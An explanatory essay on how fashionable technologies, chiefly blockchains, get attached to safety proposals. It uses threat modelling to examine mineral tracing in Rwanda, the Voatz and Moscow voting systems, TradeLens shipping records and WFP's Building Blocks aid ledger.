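# How technology fashions get attached to safety and governance proposals

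## What a technology fashion is and what a threat model is

A technology fashion is a period in which people propose one technology for many problems at once, largely because others are proposing it. Blockchains went through one around 2018. People have since made similar proposals for zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and for watermarks, which are hidden patterns in AI-generated content. Many of these proposals concern safety or public trust and use the technology as a safeguard, a technical measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm. Whether a safeguard succeeds depends on how well its guarantee, the exact property it provides if its assumptions hold, fits the threat model. A threat model is a statement of what needs protection, from whom, what those people can do, and how much failure is tolerable.

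Tantalum, a metal used in phone and laptop capacitors, provides a simple example of a poor fit. Rwanda is a leading exporter, and smugglers bring in ore from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where armed groups profit from the mines. In autumn 2018 the British start-up Circulor began tracking ore from three Rwandan mines on a blockchain, a shared record kept by several computers that makes later changes visible. The goal, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *Circulor Achieves First Ever Mine to Manufacturer Traceability of a Conflict Mineral*, was "to prove beyond doubt" that every bag of Rwandan ore came from approved conditions, without child or slave labour. Staff photographed everyone who entered a mine or sold ore and checked each face against an image on file. Each 70-kilogram sack had a tag linked to GPS coordinates, and workers scanned the tag as the sack moved. At the refinery,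 the powder coming out had to weigh the same as the ore going in.

All of this begins at the first scan, after the smuggler has finished. Even when the seller and the clerk are both known, the seller can bribe the clerk to put a clean tag on ore from a mine that an armed group controls, as Fritz Brugger pointed out in *Blockchain is great, but it can't solve everything. Take conflict minerals* (African Arguments, 2019). Circulor's chief executive acknowledged to LF Decentralized Trust that keeping the wrong material out takes separate processes on the ground. The photographs and coordinates were meant for this, but a photograph can identify the seller without showing where the seller got the ore.

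An older scheme, ITSCI, which puts numbered tags on bags of ore and doesn't rely on Circulor's ledger, gives an idea of how this works in practice. For its report *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), Global Witness interviewed four traders who sell smuggled coltan, the ore of tantalum, to ITSCI members. The traders said that the ore gets ITSCI tags, and one smuggler described an exporter's staff attaching them in Kigali, the Rwandan capital. ITSCI replied that its system is active and functioning, and pointed to its incident reports and suspensions. The traders' accounts suggest that the threat occurs when the ore is tagged, though they are not evidence that smuggled ore entered Circulor's ledger.

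### Fashionable and useful

When Route Fifty published *NIST examines blockchain misconceptions* in January 2018, hype about blockchain was still growing, and NIST, the US standards institute, had drafted a guide to correct false impressions. West Virginia ran a mobile voting pilot that used a blockchain the same year. In April 2019, Brugger placed blockchain near the peak of the "hype cycle", the rise and fall of expectations that often accompanies a new technology, and remarked that taking advantage of the hype helps to attract publicity and funding.

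A fashionable tool can still be the right one, because "fashionable" describes the people proposing it and their reasons, not whether it works. Experts differ somewhat on tantalum. Brugger sees blockchain as no improvement on older tagging schemes that run on ordinary databases. *Assessing digital traceability systems for critical mineral value chains* (Elnour, Grundel and Merket, 2026) is more favorable to tracking systems in general, including blockchain-based ones, because they reduce the opportunities to substitute or duplicate material along the way. The two views are compatible. A shared ledger gives some protection to a manufacturer who fears that a shipper will quietly rewrite the paperwork, but very little to one who fears smuggling at the mine, which was the fear that prompted the project.

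### Threat models

A landlord who lets a furnished flat wants a better lock. The lock guarantees only that, while the door is shut and locked, nobody without the key gets in quickly or quietly. Before buying it, the landlord could write down four things.

- **What needs protection:** the furniture, and the tenant's laptop.
- **From whom:** a passing thief who tries doors, and also a careless tenant who props the door open or lends out the key.
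- **With what abilities:** the thief has a screwdriver and perhaps five minutes. The tenant has a key and every right to use it.
- **At what tolerable loss:** one stolen laptop in several years, which insurance would cover.

The lock is a sensible purchase against the thief, but even the best lock does nothing against the careless tenant, because its guarantee holds only when the door is shut. Suppose the building had ten thefts last year, and in seven of them the thief walked through an open door. A perfect lock would have stopped at most three. A spring that pulls the door shut might have prevented more thefts for less money. The choice also depends on how much loss is tolerable. If the tenant keeps a valuable violin at home, one theft in several years is too many, and the landlord may need an alarm or a safe as well.

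People in computer security call this kind of thinking threat modelling. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's Guide to Threat Modeling* defines a threat, in technology, as an action that can cause harm, and adds that some security specialists use the word for the attacker instead. Under the first definition, propping the door open is a threat even though the tenant means no harm.

A widely used form of the method consists of four questions by Adam Shostack, a security consultant who previously worked on threat modelling at Microsoft. In *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says the wording came from work done between 2006 and 2014, and asks people not to rephrase the questions because each phrase has a purpose.

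1. "What are we working on?" An early version had "you", which sounded like a consultant addressing a client. "We" brings in the people who do the work and know the system.
2. "What can go wrong?" The plain wording lets executives and engineers answer together, without a dispute about what counts as a threat.
3. "What are we going to do about it?" Shostack avoids "fix", because a team may also accept a risk, transfer it (as insurance does) or drop the feature that creates it.
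4. "Did we do a good job?" This covers both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient.

Shostack suggests the questions for anything from crossing a busy street to planning a major life change. Their order matters here because a choice of tool belongs to the third question, after somebody has said what could go wrong. In a fashion, supporters tend to start with the tool and then look for a problem to which it might apply. They may still find a good match, but nobody has checked for one beforehand.

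### Hashes, signatures and blockchains

Several fashionable safeguards share a few parts. The most basic is the hash, a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from data of any length. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, turns any file, whether a contract or a film, into 64 characters. Anyone who kept the fingerprint can use it later to check whether the file has changed, but not whether its contents are accurate.

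A digital signature links a file to the holder of a key. The signer keeps a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to sign a particular file, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature guarantees that someone who held the private key signed exactly this data. A thief who copies the key can also sign, and an honest signer can mistakenly sign a false statement.

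The guarantee also rests on a mathematical assumption, that nobody can work out the private key from the public one. This kind of assumption came into doubt for some current systems in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics beneath some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The statement did not name the systems and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), inferred from the official advice that common 256-bit elliptic curves, which underlie many digital signatures, are probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, though the advice itself leaves the matter open.

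NIST (2026) urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and eight large technology companies, including Apple and Google, made a similar appeal the same week. The proposal comes with a threat and a reason to think the tool meets it, although so many simultaneous recommendations of one technology could look like a fashion. The US National Security Agency's advisory, which Tsai quotes, describes adversaries who already collect encrypted data to read later. According to Anthropic, the new standards rest on different mathematical principles without the same weaknesses. For now, outsiders must take the details on trust.

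In a blockchain, participants sign entries, a computer gathers the entries into blocks, and each block includes the hash of the block before it. Several computers keep copies of the whole chain. A ledger with three entries is enough to show the effect of this chaining, using a toy hash that can be worked out by hand. Each entry's hash is the last two digits of the sum of 7 times the previous hash, 10 times the mine's number, and the weight in kilograms. For the first entry, the previous hash is 0.

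| Entry | Mine | Weight | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 70 kg to 90 kg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 70 kg | 0 + 40 + 70 = 110 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 2 | 65 kg | 70 + 20 + 65 = 155 | 55 | 95 |
| 3 | 4 | 68 kg | 385 + 40 + 68 = 493 | 93 | 73 |

Suppose a dishonest trader later changes the first weight from 70 to 90 kilograms. The first fingerprint becomes 30, but the second entry still contains the old value, 10, and the mismatch reveals the change. A more careful trader would recalculate the whole chain. That version is consistent, but it ends in 73, while everyone else's copy ends in 93. Detecting this change therefore depends on other people keeping copies and comparing them. *Blockchain Technology Overview* (Yaga, Mell and colleagues, 2018), the finished version of NIST's guide, accordingly describes blockchains as "tamper evident". The toy rule is far too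 weak for real use, because 80 kilograms from mine 3 would also give 10. A real hash function makes such a coincidence infeasible to find.

Now suppose that the first sack came from Congo, and that the clerk typed "mine 4, 70 kg" anyway. The fingerprints are still 10, 55 and 93. Recalculating them or comparing copies cannot expose the false entry, because the ledger is identical to one in which the entry is true. This is the input problem, often called the oracle problem. A record that nobody can alter may still have been false at entry. Adding more computers does not help, since each would store the same false line. The problem was known while blockchain was in fashion. Route Fifty's *Blockchain 101* (2018) lists questions that NIST wanted agencies to answer before they adopted a blockchain, including how to detect false data at entry.

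NIST (2018) treats the separate question of who may write to the ledger as critical to the design. Anyone may join an open, or permissionless, blockchain, so the network needs a rule that makes it expensive for one party to outvote the rest, such as requiring large amounts of computation. Only approved parties may write to or maintain a permissioned blockchain, which makes it faster and cheaper but means that users must again trust whoever does the approving. Circulor built its first trial on Ethereum, an open blockchain, then moved to a permissioned system because Ethereum was slow and its fees were hard to predict. The few parties that maintain a permissioned ledger can replace every copy if they all agree to rewrite it, so Elnour and colleagues call retrospective changes difficult under good governance, "though not impossible".

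The same report separates proof of transaction, a consistent trail of who held the material, from proof of origin, a physical test of where the material came from. Circulor's ledger could supply the trail, but Circulor's stated goal was to prove where every bag came from and under what conditions, which also required evidence of origin. Germany's geological institute developed such a test for coltan, an "analytical fingerprint" that compares an ore's chemistry with that of its claimed source. The test costs more than a tag and cannot follow a sack through the supply chain, but it examines the ore itself. An expert whom Global Witness consulted said Rwanda has repeatedly refused to apply it. Rwanda has questioned its reliability.

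### Four questions for each case

The tantalum project suggests four questions for any safeguard that comes out of a fashion: what the tool guarantees, what the threat was, where the guarantee fails to cover the threat, and what happened. In Rwanda, the tool guaranteed that later changes to a record would show, and the threat was smuggled ore with a false origin. The tool did not guarantee that the origin recorded at the first scan was true. The system went live and handled several hundred transactions a day, but that figure measures use, not how much smuggled ore the checks at the mine kept out. A gap in the design is a reason to expect failure, but establishing that failure occurred takes separate evidence.

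Well-known cases are also likely to over-represent failures, because people remember and write about projects that went wrong more than safeguards that work quietly. A collection of failures can explain how a tool fails to address a threat, but it cannot show how often fashionable tools fail, since ten failures could come from twenty projects or two thousand. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to list projects without regard to their results and then check each one. Elnour and colleagues did part of this by mapping 27 digital traceability systems. Their descriptions of eleven mention a blockchain, years after the peak that Brugger described. But they present the comparison as an aid to analysis and do not rate the individual systems, so it gives no count of successes or failures.

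## Blockchain voting in West Virginia and Moscow

Outside researchers analyzed the blockchain voting systems that West Virginia used in 2018 and Moscow used in 2019. Both systems protected votes only after they reached the ledger, but much of the danger arose before then.

West Virginia started its project to help deployed soldiers vote. Mac Warner, who oversaw the state's elections as secretary of state from 2017, said unreliable mail had kept him from voting while he was deployed in 2012 and 2014 (Associated Press, 2019). In *Under the Hood*, Moore and Sawhney (2019) put 2016 turnout at 6.9 percent for US citizens living overseas and 72 percent for those at home. Sawhney is the chief executive of Voatz, the Boston company whose smartphone app Warner's staff chose.

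Fewer than 20 people used the app in a first trial, held in two counties during the May 2018 primary. In the November midterms, 24 of the state's 55 counties took part. Of 183 eligible voters, 160 downloaded the app, 147 proved their identity and 144 voted. Tusk Montgomery Philanthropies, which belongs to the venture capitalist Bradley Tusk, provided the money. Tusk told WV MetroNews, "Democracy would work a lot better if more people can vote."

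The state announced the plan in August 2018, while Americans worried about foreign meddling in the midterms. Critics warned of hacking, and Warner replied that the system was secure (Reints, 2018, *West Virginia Offers Mobile Voting for Troops Abroad This November*). The project therefore had to address hacking as well as slow mail. The phone app dealt with slow mail, while the blockchain was part of the answer to hackers. Warner's stated goals included "immutable storage of ballots on a blockchain infrastructure".

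### What Voatz claimed

A voter scanned an identity document, took a short video selfie and marked the ballot on the phone. The system then replaced the voter's name with an anonymous number and sent the vote to a permissioned blockchain. Thirty-two servers, half hosted by Amazon and half by Microsoft, each kept a copy. Voatz sent a receipt to both the voter and Warner's office. After the polls closed, county staff printed each vote on card and fed it into their usual counting machine.

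*The Ballot is Busted Before the Blockchain* (Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, 2020) collected further claims from Voatz's public FAQ. The company said that it encrypted votes "end to end", that it anonymised voters twice, and that the app would not run on a phone with a compromised operating system. It published no formal description of the design, citing its intellectual property. When a University of Michigan researcher probed the app in 2018, Voatz reported the researcher to the authorities, and the FBI opened an investigation.

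The ledger guaranteed less than the FAQ implied. Its 32 copies would expose a change made to a vote after it was stored, but not one made before it reached the ledger.

### What the MIT researchers found

Specter, Koppel and Weitzner, all at MIT, had neither Voatz's server code nor permission to test its live system. They decompiled the version of the Android app current on 1 January 2020, worked out what responses it needed from a server, and wrote a substitute server of about 1,200 lines. They ran mock elections on their own phones and deliberately avoided contacting Voatz's machines.

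Specter and colleagues could not see the real ledger, so they assumed that it recorded every message and that its records were secure, monitored and impossible to change. They then worked out what different attackers could still do. The main results are below, with the effect on such a ledger added.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could do | What a perfect ledger would contain |
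|---|---|---|
| The voter's phone | Read, change or block the vote while the screen shows a normal confirmation | The changed vote, or nothing |
| The Voatz server that receives votes from phones | Read, change or invent votes | The changed or invented vote |
| Only the network connection | Work out the choice from the length of the encrypted message | The correct vote, which is no longer secret |

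They also pointed out that an outside company checked voters' identities and received their photographs, names and addresses, and that the only notice of this in the app was a small logo.

Suppose a soldier picks Adams, but malware on the phone sends a vote for Baker. The server passes that vote on, and all 32 copies record it. Every hash matches, the county prints a ballot for Baker, and the counting machine reads it correctly. This is the same input problem as with the sack of ore. A digital signature from the phone would not help, because malware that controls the phone could get the false vote signed too.

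The app sent votes to an ordinary server instead of writing them directly to the blockchain, and the researchers found nothing in the app that checked whether a vote had reached the blockchain unchanged. Consistent with this, Voatz told SearchSecurity that the app communicates with the blockchain "via the core relay servers".

The receipts were a better defence than the ledger. A soldier who opened the receipt on a second, clean device might notice the name Baker and ask to vote again. But an attacker who controlled the server could send a false receipt, and under the 2018 process, a soldier who noticed an error would have to give up ballot secrecy to correct it. The official audit compared receipts with printed ballots, but both came from data that had already passed through the phone and the server, so they could match and both be wrong.

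### Voatz's reply and the state's decision

Voatz responded on 13 February 2020, the day the report came out. It said that the researchers had tested an app at least 27 versions old, had never connected to its real servers, and had drawn false conclusions from a server they made up. It added that its nine government pilots, with fewer than 600 voters in total, had run without reported problems.

The researchers replied the next day that their version had been the newest on the app store in mid-January, and that Voatz had not explained how any later version fixed the flaws. On the servers, MeriTalk quoted them as saying "the tampering will occur before the vote reaches this part of the process". This is a good answer for attacks on the phone, but Voatz had a stronger point about its servers, since a reconstruction cannot show every defence the real servers had.

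An audit soon gave better evidence on the servers. Voatz and Tusk's philanthropy had hired the security firm Trail of Bits in December 2019 and given it more than 168,000 lines of source code, including code for the core server. Trail of Bits' *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) confirmed the issues that MIT had reported and listed 79 findings, a third of them of high severity. Of the 48 technical findings, Voatz had fixed eight and partly fixed six by late February. The auditors, who had no running system to test, also praised the code as readable and free of most common mistakes. In July, Voatz published *A Brief Technical Analysis of Claims Made by Some Researchers from MIT* (2020), which again called the researchers' approach fundamentally flawed.

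On 28 February, two weeks after the MIT report and before the audit came out, Warner announced that West Virginia would use a service from Democracy Live in the May primary, as Collier (2020) reported. A state lawyer cited the security concerns in the MIT report but left open a return to Voatz if the company resolved them, according to Government Technology's *West Virginia Pauses Use of Voatz Voting App Cites Security*. MeriTalk reported that Tusk's philanthropy also paid for the replacement. Voters could fill in a ballot online and print it for mailing, but the West Virginia Secretary of State's Office also describes electronic return through a portal, so the state kept online voting after dropping the blockchain.

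Neither the researchers nor the auditors reported that anybody had changed a real vote, but that is only weak evidence of safety. A vote changed by malware would look normal to officials, and a foreign government would have little reason to tamper with an election in which 144 people used the app.

### Moscow publishes its code

Moscow was more open than West Virginia. It planned to let voters in three of its 45 districts vote online for the city parliament on 8 September 2019. In July it published part of the source code and offered up to 2 million rubles (about $30,000) to anyone who could break the system. One challenge was to decrypt sample messages within 12 hours, the length of the voting day. *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (Gaudry and Golovnev, 2019) describes how two attacks succeeded.

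Pierrick Gaudry found the first flaw in Moscow's system. The system encrypted each vote three times, but all three keys were so short that an ordinary desktop computer could work out each private key in five to nine minutes. The encrypted ballots were to go onto a permissioned version of the Ethereum blockchain, where people could look them up, so anyone with the keys could have followed the results all day. Russian law forbids publishing results while voting continues. The city replaced the triple encryption with a single, much longer key.

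The blockchain may have contributed to this mistake. The original design decrypted votes in a program on the ledger, and the programming language for such programs handles whole numbers only up to 256 bits. The keys were just short enough to fit. Gaudry and Golovnev call this link speculation, but the designers did confirm that they moved decryption off the blockchain because they had no time to write code for larger numbers.

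Alexander Golovnev broke the repaired version and explained how in *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (2019). The encryption hid a candidate's number by multiplying it by a random square, in arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime. With the small prime 7, the squares are 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying candidate number 2 by any of these gives 2, 4 or 1, which are all squares. Multiplying candidate number 3 by them gives 3, 6 or 5, none of which are squares. An observer can therefore use the product to tell the two candidates apart without the key. In the real system, the same test sorted all candidates into two groups, and in a race between two front-runners it could reveal most votes.

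Officials at first denied that this was a threat, but the code that volunteers received in a public test on 28 August, one day after the date on Golovnev's note, contained a repair. The repair appeared in the published code on 6 September, two days before the election. This sequence comes from Gaudry and Golovnev's account. *Going from Bad to Worse* (Park, Specter and colleagues, 2020) differs, saying that Moscow seemed to have largely ignored the second warning.

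More than 10,000 people voted online, and in one of the three districts fewer than 100 votes separated the top two candidates. That evening the organisers put the private key on the blockchain so that voters could check the count. A few hours later they cut off public access to the ledger. Gaudry and Golovnev thought this was a quick response to press reports about privacy. A voter who could find their own decrypted ballot could also show it to an employer or a vote buyer. Journalists at the news site Meduza had saved a copy of the ledger and decrypted 9,810 ballots. The figures raised questions about the election's fairness, but Gaudry and Golovnev thought they were not enough on their own to support a conclusion.

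Public testing clearly improved the encryption. It is harder to see what the ledger contributed, because it was useful to voters only while they could read it, and the organisers could cut off their access at any time.

### Five requirements for an election

Moscow's organisers ran into a conflict that makes elections unusually hard to secure. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a tension between convincing evidence that the result is correct and convincing assurance that no evidence exists of how any person voted. A bank can keep a full record of who paid whom and refund a customer after a fraud, but an election office can't keep a record of how each person voted or restore a stolen vote afterwards.

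Elections also face different attackers. Park and colleagues estimate that preparing a phone attack on an election might cost $6 million, while one candidate's campaign in the 2016 presidential race spent about $768 million. Park and colleagues set five minimum requirements for a political election and use a deliberately simple design to test blockchains, in which each registered voter receives one digital coin and spends it on a candidate.

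The first requirement is ballot secrecy. Nobody should be able to learn how another person voted, and voters should not be able to prove how they voted, even if they want to. The coin design fails because every payment is public. A permissioned ledger can restrict who reads it, but then voters cannot check the count. Zero-knowledge proofs can hide the payments while letting people check the total, but they don't stop a vote buyer from watching the voter's screen or a voter from revealing the choice voluntarily.

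A voting system has **software independence**, a term from Rivest and Wack, if an unnoticed software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. A system that scans paper ballots can meet this standard even if the scanner misreads them, because people can count the paper by hand. The coin design has no such independent record, so if the phone's software changes a vote, every later record repeats the change.

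Park and colleagues also require **voter-verifiable ballots**, meaning that voters can check their ballot before they cast it. Voters who use pen and paper can look at the mark they made, but voters who use an app have to rely on a screen controlled by the suspect software, and the ledger doesn't affect what that screen displays.

**Contestability** requires that a voter who finds an error have evidence that would convince other people. A soldier who chose Adams but finds Baker on the ledger has only their memory to offer, and the unaltered ledger entry would count as evidence against them.

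A blockchain does best on **auditing**, the requirement that somebody checks the evidence, but auditors of a ledger can only confirm that votes didn't change after they were entered. A risk-limiting audit of paper ballots tests the announced result. Officials draw a random sample and keep counting until they have strong statistical support for the announced winner or have counted every ballot. With a risk limit of 5 percent, the audit has at least a 95 percent chance of correcting a wrong result. For a national election, the sample can be less than 1 percent of ballots, according to Quanta Magazine's *Cryptography Pioneer Seeks Secure Elections the Low-Tech Way* (2020).

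Paper gives this protection only if officials store it carefully and use it. Bernhard and colleagues found that in 2016 no US state had adequate laws to preserve the paper trail. A badly run paper election can also fail several of the five requirements, though changing millions of paper ballots takes far more people than changing millions of electronic ones.

Ronald Rivest, who co-wrote the five requirements and co-invented the widely used RSA encryption system, described the mismatch more bluntly at a security conference three days before West Virginia dropped Voatz. He said using a blockchain for voting is "like trying to use a combination lock to put out a kitchen fire", according to a report carried by Vulners. *Cryptographers Panel Tackles Espionage, Elections & Blockchain* (Peters, 2020) quotes another of his phrases, "garbage in, garbage stored forever", from the same panel.

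### The case for phones and for ledgers

Supporters of mobile voting make a serious argument that it improves access. Overseas voters in West Virginia could already choose to receive their ballots by mail, fax or email, none of which offers the supervision of a polling booth. Without an app, a soldier who lacks dependable mail may not vote at all. Paper ballots are also hard for some voters within the state to use. The state's lawyer said that Democracy Live lets blind voters mark a ballot without help, as reported in WV MetroNews' *Secretary of State opts for different voting application for electronic absentee ballots* (2020).

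Anthony Fowler of the University of Chicago compared overseas voters in counties that did and did not offer the app, and found that the option raised ballot requests by six to nine percentage points, Mistich reported. Park and colleagues summarise studies elsewhere that found no effect on turnout in Switzerland, a slight fall in Belgium and a slight rise in Canada. A state might reasonably accept more risk for a few hundred people who could not otherwise vote than for a whole electorate. That is a reason to allow voting by phone, but it would apply equally if Voatz had stored the votes in an ordinary database rather than on a blockchain.

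The best argument for the ledger itself comes from end-to-end verifiable voting, a family of schemes that let voters check that the count includes their votes without revealing them. Keeler and Smyth (2026) explain a typical scheme in *Secrecy and Verifiability*. Voters encrypt their choices with the organisers' public key, so that only the matching private key can decrypt them. The encrypted ballots go onto a public bulletin board, a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter. Some kinds of encryption let the organisers add up the encrypted votes and decrypt only the total. They then publish a proof that the total is right, which anyone can check.

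Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, has defended using a blockchain as an election bulletin board, while warning that people often underestimate the technical difficulties. In *Surprise, blockchains won't fix Internet voting*, ekr (2023) replies that elections need only part of what a blockchain offers. A currency must establish the order of payments, or people could spend a coin twice. In a verifiable election, signatures and proofs already show whether the listed ballots are valid and the count is right.

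Dishonest officials could still show Alice a list that includes her vote and show everyone else a list without it. Printing the list's hash in a newspaper would be a cheap way to rule this out, because Alice and everyone else could check their lists against the same hash. A blockchain could also do this, but it would require more complicated software and, on an open network, involve fees and delays that an attacker could increase on election day.

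### Online voting in 2025 and 2026

Tusk has continued to fund mobile voting. In November 2025 the Mobile Voting Foundation, which Tusk leads, announced VoteSecure, open-source software for end-to-end verifiable voting on phones. The company Free & Fair built it. In 2019, researchers from the same company helped write a public list of unanswered questions about Voatz.

Twenty-one computer scientists, including Rivest and Specter, rejected the new system in CITP's *Internet voting is insecure and should not be used in public elections* (2026), a statement on a Princeton University technology policy blog. They never mention blockchains. Their first objection is still that malware on a phone can send a different vote from the one the voter chose. They also cite a newly discovered flaw in VoteSecure that would let an attacker steal votes, and note that the software is a cryptographic core for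 a product that nobody has completed yet. Free & Fair's developers had answered an earlier critique of VoteSecure by saying that they shared many of the critics' goals but disagreed about what is achievable when people vote unsupervised.

Unlike Voatz's ledger, verification gives voters a way to detect that their phone has changed their vote, but few people are likely to use it. If malware changed 2,000 of 100,000 votes and 3 percent of voters ran the check, about 60 people would discover that their votes had been changed. The signatories argue that those voters could not prove it, and that officials cannot cancel an election on the word of a few dozen people, some of whom might be lying.

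A reader commenting on the statement raised the counterexample of Estonia, which has used internet voting regularly for years. One signatory replied that Estonia relies on national identity cards with built-in cryptography, which the United States lacks, and on trust in the government that issues them. The signatory credited Estonia with long experience of resisting Russian cyberattacks but said that its voters' own devices remain open to attack.

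## Shared ledgers for aid, trade and web certificates

While West Virginia was trying out its voting app, companies and aid agencies were proposing blockchains for records shared by organisations that might cheat or distrust one another. In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, specialists in measuring the results of aid projects, looked for evidence that such ledgers had helped anyone. Through internet searches they found 43 blockchain projects in international development, many of which came with grand claims. They then contacted several blockchain firms by email, by phone and in person to ask for data on results, how the firms monitored their projects, and what they were adapting before any expansion.

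*Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018) reported that no firm was willing to share any of this. The searches had turned up plenty of press releases, white papers and "persuasively written articles" (quoted in CryptoGlobe's *Research study no evidence of success for blockchain based solutions*, 2018), but no documentation of the results that these texts claimed.

Vota's headline turned this into "43 Projects and Zero Impact Found". One reader suggested replacing "found" with "measured", and Burg wrote below the article that the three had not debunked anything and had not meant to. The reader had a point, because a firm might have nothing to show if its project had failed, if the project was too new to have results, or if the firm preferred to keep its data private. Another reader complained that the article did not name the 43 projects, which made the count hard to check. Still, the review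 should have worried a buyer, since the three noted that other technologies in development do come with lessons learned. FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018) had observed two months earlier that start-ups were quick to announce successful pilots but often gave no metrics.

### TradeLens and the false manifest

A container that crosses an ocean needs paperwork from the exporter, the shipping line, two ports and at least two customs offices. In 2018 the Danish shipping company Maersk and IBM announced TradeLens, a blockchain platform to reduce this costly paper trail (Reuters, *Maersk, IBM discontinue shipping blockchain platform*, 2022). IBM (2021) described it as "open and neutral" and said it would foster collaboration and trust across the supply chain. The consultancy ABI Research reported that by mid-2019 five of the six largest ocean carriers,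 which carried more than half of the world's container volume, were using it.

Maersk's rivals had reason to distrust the platform, because Maersk was one of their biggest competitors and had helped to build it. If the records were in an ordinary database, whoever ran it could secretly change an arrival time in a dispute over a late delivery, for example. A permissioned blockchain with copies at several carriers would expose the change, so the guarantee did address one real threat.

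The shared ledger did not solve fraud by the exporter. Suppose an exporter declares 20 tonnes of ceramic tiles but loads 20 tonnes of lithium batteries, which can catch fire and cost more to ship. The exporter signs the false manifest, and the carrier, the ports and the customs offices all store it. Every hash matches, and the batteries are stowed next to furniture. This is the same input problem as with the sack of ore from Congo.

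To verify what a container holds, someone has to scan it or open the doors. Sharing records can help a little. If the exporter declares 20 tonnes and the port's crane measures 26, a computer that has both figures can flag the container for inspection. An ordinary database can make the same comparison, and the check won't catch an exporter who lies about the contents but declares the right weight. A signed manifest also makes it harder for the exporter to deny having made a false declaration, though a signature on an ordinary file does the same.

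When Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close TradeLens, Maersk (2022) said that they had built "a viable platform" but that it had not become commercially viable because it lacked the full global industry collaboration it needed. Maersk had some reason to blame the market instead of its product, but ABI Research also called the application viable and effective, and PierNext's *The closure of TradeLens*, from the Port of Barcelona, credited the platform with showing that a blockchain can solve several problems in tracing cargo. None of these accounts mentions tampering. The closure is evidence about the business, but it is little evidence of whether the ledger would have exposed a changed record.

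*The blockchain paradox*, written some years earlier by the sociologist and economist Vili Lehdonvirta, separates enforcing rules from making them. A network of computers may enforce a rule impartially, but people still have to decide what the rule is. On a shipping platform, they also have to decide who may join and who pays. Banks handled this by setting up SWIFT, a cooperative that carries payment messages between them and whose board they elect. Lehdonvirta argues that once members trust a board to make the rules, they can also let it run a conventional system, so they no longer need a blockchain. Lehdonvirta allows that a blockchain might still offer better availability or data integrity. The argument implies that the hard part for TradeLens was persuading competitors to accept common rules, which the ledger could not do.

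### Building Blocks

The best-known project from the same period that is still running is Building Blocks, which the United Nations World Food Programme (WFP) started in 2017. An early pilot gave accounts to 10,000 Syrian refugees in Jordan's Azraq camp. Refugees confirm food purchases in a shop with an iris scan, and the system deducts the price from their balance. WFP first tried an open blockchain but switched to a private, permissioned one for reasons of speed, cost and privacy.

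One benefit was lower bank fees. WFP kept the refugees' accounts itself instead of paying local financial firms, which saved about US$40,000 a month, or 98 percent of the earlier fees, according to WFP figures in ITU's *Security Aspects of Distributed Ledger Technologies*. WFP's *Building Blocks* reports total savings of US$3.5 million on transfers worth US$555 million, or about 0.6 percent. The savings came from removing the intermediary, which WFP could also have done with its own database of balances. When the writer David Gerard examined the early system, only one organisation was on it, so Vota described it as closer to "four redundant databases".

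Building Blocks had a harder job in Ukraine, where dozens of agencies gave out cash after Russia's invasion in 2022. A family could receive the same help from two agencies while another family got none, usually because of poor coordination rather than theft. Before paying, an agency uploads its list of recipients with encrypted identifiers in place of names. Building Blocks compares the list with other agencies' records and flags overlaps, and the agency then decides whether to pay.

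WFP's *Building Blocks Ukraine Unintended Assistance Overlap Prevention Report* (2022) covers the first four months. Eighteen organisations checked planned payments of 10.5 billion hryvnias to about a million households and held back 1.2 billion (US$35 million), or roughly 12 percent. An evaluation WFP published in February 2025 put the savings at more than US$170 million by the end of 2023. In 2026 WFP reported savings of US$288 million since 2022 and counted 159 organisations.

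These are estimates of what agencies would otherwise have paid twice, and any errors in the lists affect them. Some organisations forgot to multiply a monthly payment by three months. Others loaded the same file more than once, so the system counted their own payments as duplicates and overstated the savings. WFP checked 1.7 million records row by row and asked every organisation to review its data. This is another case of the input problem, which people solved by checking and correcting the entries.

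Other errors were harder to find. Tonea and Palacios (2022), in *Registration, Targeting and Deduplication*, interviewed 33 people involved in the response. Agencies compared only heads of households, but every adult in Ukraine has a separate tax number, so a husband and wife could each register as head of the same family and pass the check. Some interviewees also said that families appeared in the system months before receiving any money. If a second agency turned such a family away, the system would record a saving even though the family had not yet been paid. A saving this large probably still reflects a lot of real overlap, but using a ledger that is hard to alter would not fix either problem.

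### Who maintains the aid ledger

WFP has described the chain as a neutral network with no single owner, made up of servers "independently operated by each participating organization". This independence matters because if a forger recalculates the whole chain, others can detect it only by comparing it with a copy the forger doesn't control.

The ledger has had few independent copies. ITU counted two nodes, the computers that maintain it. WFP's *Building Blocks Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2023) listed two full members, WFP and UN Women, and said that full members must run their own nodes. Of the eighteen organisations in Ukraine, only WFP was a full member. The other seventeen used the system as a free service with WFP's direct support, and the 2025 evaluation still treated full membership as a long-term prospect. Tonea and Palacios had recommended in 2022 that no single agency host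 such a system and that other agencies set up nodes.

By February 2026 Building Blocks had reached about six million people and handled more than US$760 million, according to UN Innovation Network's *How the Building Blocks blockchain network is transforming humanitarian aid* (2026). Its project manager was still looking for full members, and the article names only WFP and UN Women. A charity in Ukraine that uses the free service therefore trusts WFP much as it would if WFP ran a database.

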